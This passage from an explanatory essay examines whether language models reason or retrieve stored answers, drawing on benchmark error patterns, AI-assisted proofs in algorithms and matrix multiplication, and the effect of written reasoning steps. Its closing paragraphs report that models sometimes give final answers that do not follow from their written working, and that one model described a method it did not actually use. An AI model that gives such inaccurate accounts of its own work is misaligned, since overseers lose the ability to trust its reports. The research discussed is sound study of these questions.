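The gap between 98% and 92% is smaller than random slips would produce, so it need not be a sign of shallow understanding. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time. Its errors must therefore cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost score came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

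The clusters are narrower than you would expect if models couldn't do a whole type of task. Failing one question hardly predicted failing the others in its family. Among the top 12 models, most families with any error had errors on only one question, and different models tended to fail the same one. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question, which accounted for 78 errors, while the other three together accounted for 11.

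A narrow rule that covered three versions and missed the fourth could produce this pattern. But in many cases the model probably failed because it misread a picture. Kelly and colleagues used another model to classify the mistakes, and it classified 73% of wrong answers as errors of visual perception. More than half of the counting errors were off by one. Only 8% of wrong answers came from treating a changed question as the familiar one or accepting a false premise, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with an altered condition. These errors most resemble a lookup, and they made up less than 1% of all answers, though many of the questions had no familiar version for the model to confuse them with.

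Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions because earlier models had failed them, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody tested whether they would answer all four versions correctly four times.

### Problems with no stored answer

The best model in that exam, GPT-6.2 Astra, also helped solve an open problem in computer science. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster way to find minimum spanning trees. Given the cost of each possible cable between towns, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns. The new algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to the number of possible cables and makes no random choices. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades. In their paper, quoted by the computer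 scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Khanna and colleagues write that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

The next day, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, an operation on square grids of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n × n grids takes about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to the quarters of a larger grid reduces the total to about n^2.81 steps. Later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it could eventually reach 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25,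 in October, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. The November paper proves that no method can have a lower exponent, and there is a formal version of the exponent in the proof checker Lean.

Neither answer could have been in the training data, so no version of the stored-answer claim can explain them. A model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have answered 2 rather than 2.25. A similarity-weighted average of earlier results can't explain the answers either. Averaging the 2.37 that researchers had reached with the 2 that many expected would not produce a method or a proof, even though 2.25 lies between them.

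Questioners also can't accidentally give away the answer to an open problem, because nobody knows it yet. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell mentions this risk in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but it was reacting to small movements that questioners made without noticing, and it failed when they didn't know the answer. People did choose which open problems to try, though, and successes attract far more attention than failed attempts.

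Repeated attempts can make rare successes look routine. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a company that runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one solution. Open problems therefore measure the best a model can do, while *Humanity's First Exam* measures how reliably it does simple things, so a model can be very strong on open problems and still uneven on simple ones.

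### Recombination or reasoning?

Every proof that Lean accepts consists of steps allowed by a small, fixed set of rules, so every such proof recombines known parts, whoever found it. If that were enough to make something a lookup, all of mathematics would be lookup. Defenders of the lookup-table view can object that the models only recombined techniques that mathematicians had already published, but this objection is informative only if they specify how large the borrowed parts are.

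Selecting the techniques is the harder part of the task. Suppose a proof needs 20 techniques in the right order from a stock of 1,000. There are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences, so a system that chose at random would almost certainly not find the right one, even with a perfect checker and a billion attempts. Something must guide the choice at each step. Similarity to earlier proofs may provide much of this guidance, as it does for human mathematicians, but each technique also has conditions, and if the problem doesn't meet them, using a technique that looks suitable will leave a gap in the proof.

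By common definitions, a process that finds such steps and connects them correctly is reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, stressing novelty to exclude memorised solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes it as linking intermediate steps that follow from one another until they reach a sound conclusion. Judged only as a finished product, a valid proof of an open problem meets both definitions. People still disagree about how the model found the proof, and checking the proof cannot settle that.

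Two tests could narrow the disagreement. Experts could look for the longest part of the argument that already exists in print. If a little-known paper contains the central idea and lacks only a few routine steps, the model's main achievement was finding the paper, but if the largest borrowed parts are standard lemmas, the model contributed much more. Researchers could also remove a technique from the training data and see whether a model reinvents it. The experiment with the missing XOR entry did this on a tiny scale, but a frontier model would have to be retrained.

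Altered problems offer a test that is easier to run. A researcher could change one condition so that a technique no longer applies but the problem looks almost the same. A system that selects techniques by surface resemblance should still use the old one, as the models did with the small kiwis, while a system that checks the conditions should try something else. This test would connect the two kinds of evidence, since the failures on altered problems come mostly from easy questions and the successes on open ones come from research problems.

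### What written steps add

None of the open problems required a network to produce a proof in a single pass. The number of layers limits how many steps a network can carry out in sequence in one pass, but the next pass can read what the model has written. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to a million layer computations in sequence, although only the text and the activations stored with it carry over from one token to the next.

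This makes a large difference even if each pass only looks something up. To add 1 to a binary number of any length, you need just three rules, applied from the right:

1. If the digit is 1, write 0 and move one place to the left.
2. If the digit is 0, write 1 and stop.
3. If there is no digit left, write 1 and stop.

The rules turn 1011 into 1100, or 11 into 12 in ordinary notation. They form a lookup table with three entries, but with a place to write, they make an algorithm that works for infinitely many numbers. Alan Turing's original model of a computer likewise has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. A language model can use written text as its tape, up to the length it can handle.

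Experiments confirm that models do better when they write out their reasoning. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 42% of a sample of GSM8K problems when it had to answer directly and 90% when it wrote out its steps. Kelly and colleagues compared Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high effort, where it averaged 29 and 6,616 reasoning tokens per question. Its score for getting whole families right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks, presumably because more writing doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture.

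GPT-4o's score fell from 90% to 70% when the questions contained typing errors, even though it still wrote out its steps. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and marked only the last. Models with publicly available weights became less accurate as the number of earlier problems increased. In a long text, attention has to pick out the relevant lines from everything the model has written, and earlier work can interfere.

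Studies of a single pass can therefore show which operations a network has available, but not everything the whole system can do with them. Llama's bag of heuristics for arithmetic, for example, might serve as one step in a longer calculation that follows a general method. A model's description of its method also does not reliably show which operations it used, since Haiku described one method of addition and used another.

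A model's final answer sometimes doesn't follow from its written steps. When Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3 on products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working with at least one mistake. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text tasks, Kelly and colleagues found that the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different final answer. Researchers can test whether a model uses a written step by intervening on it, much as they do on internal activity.
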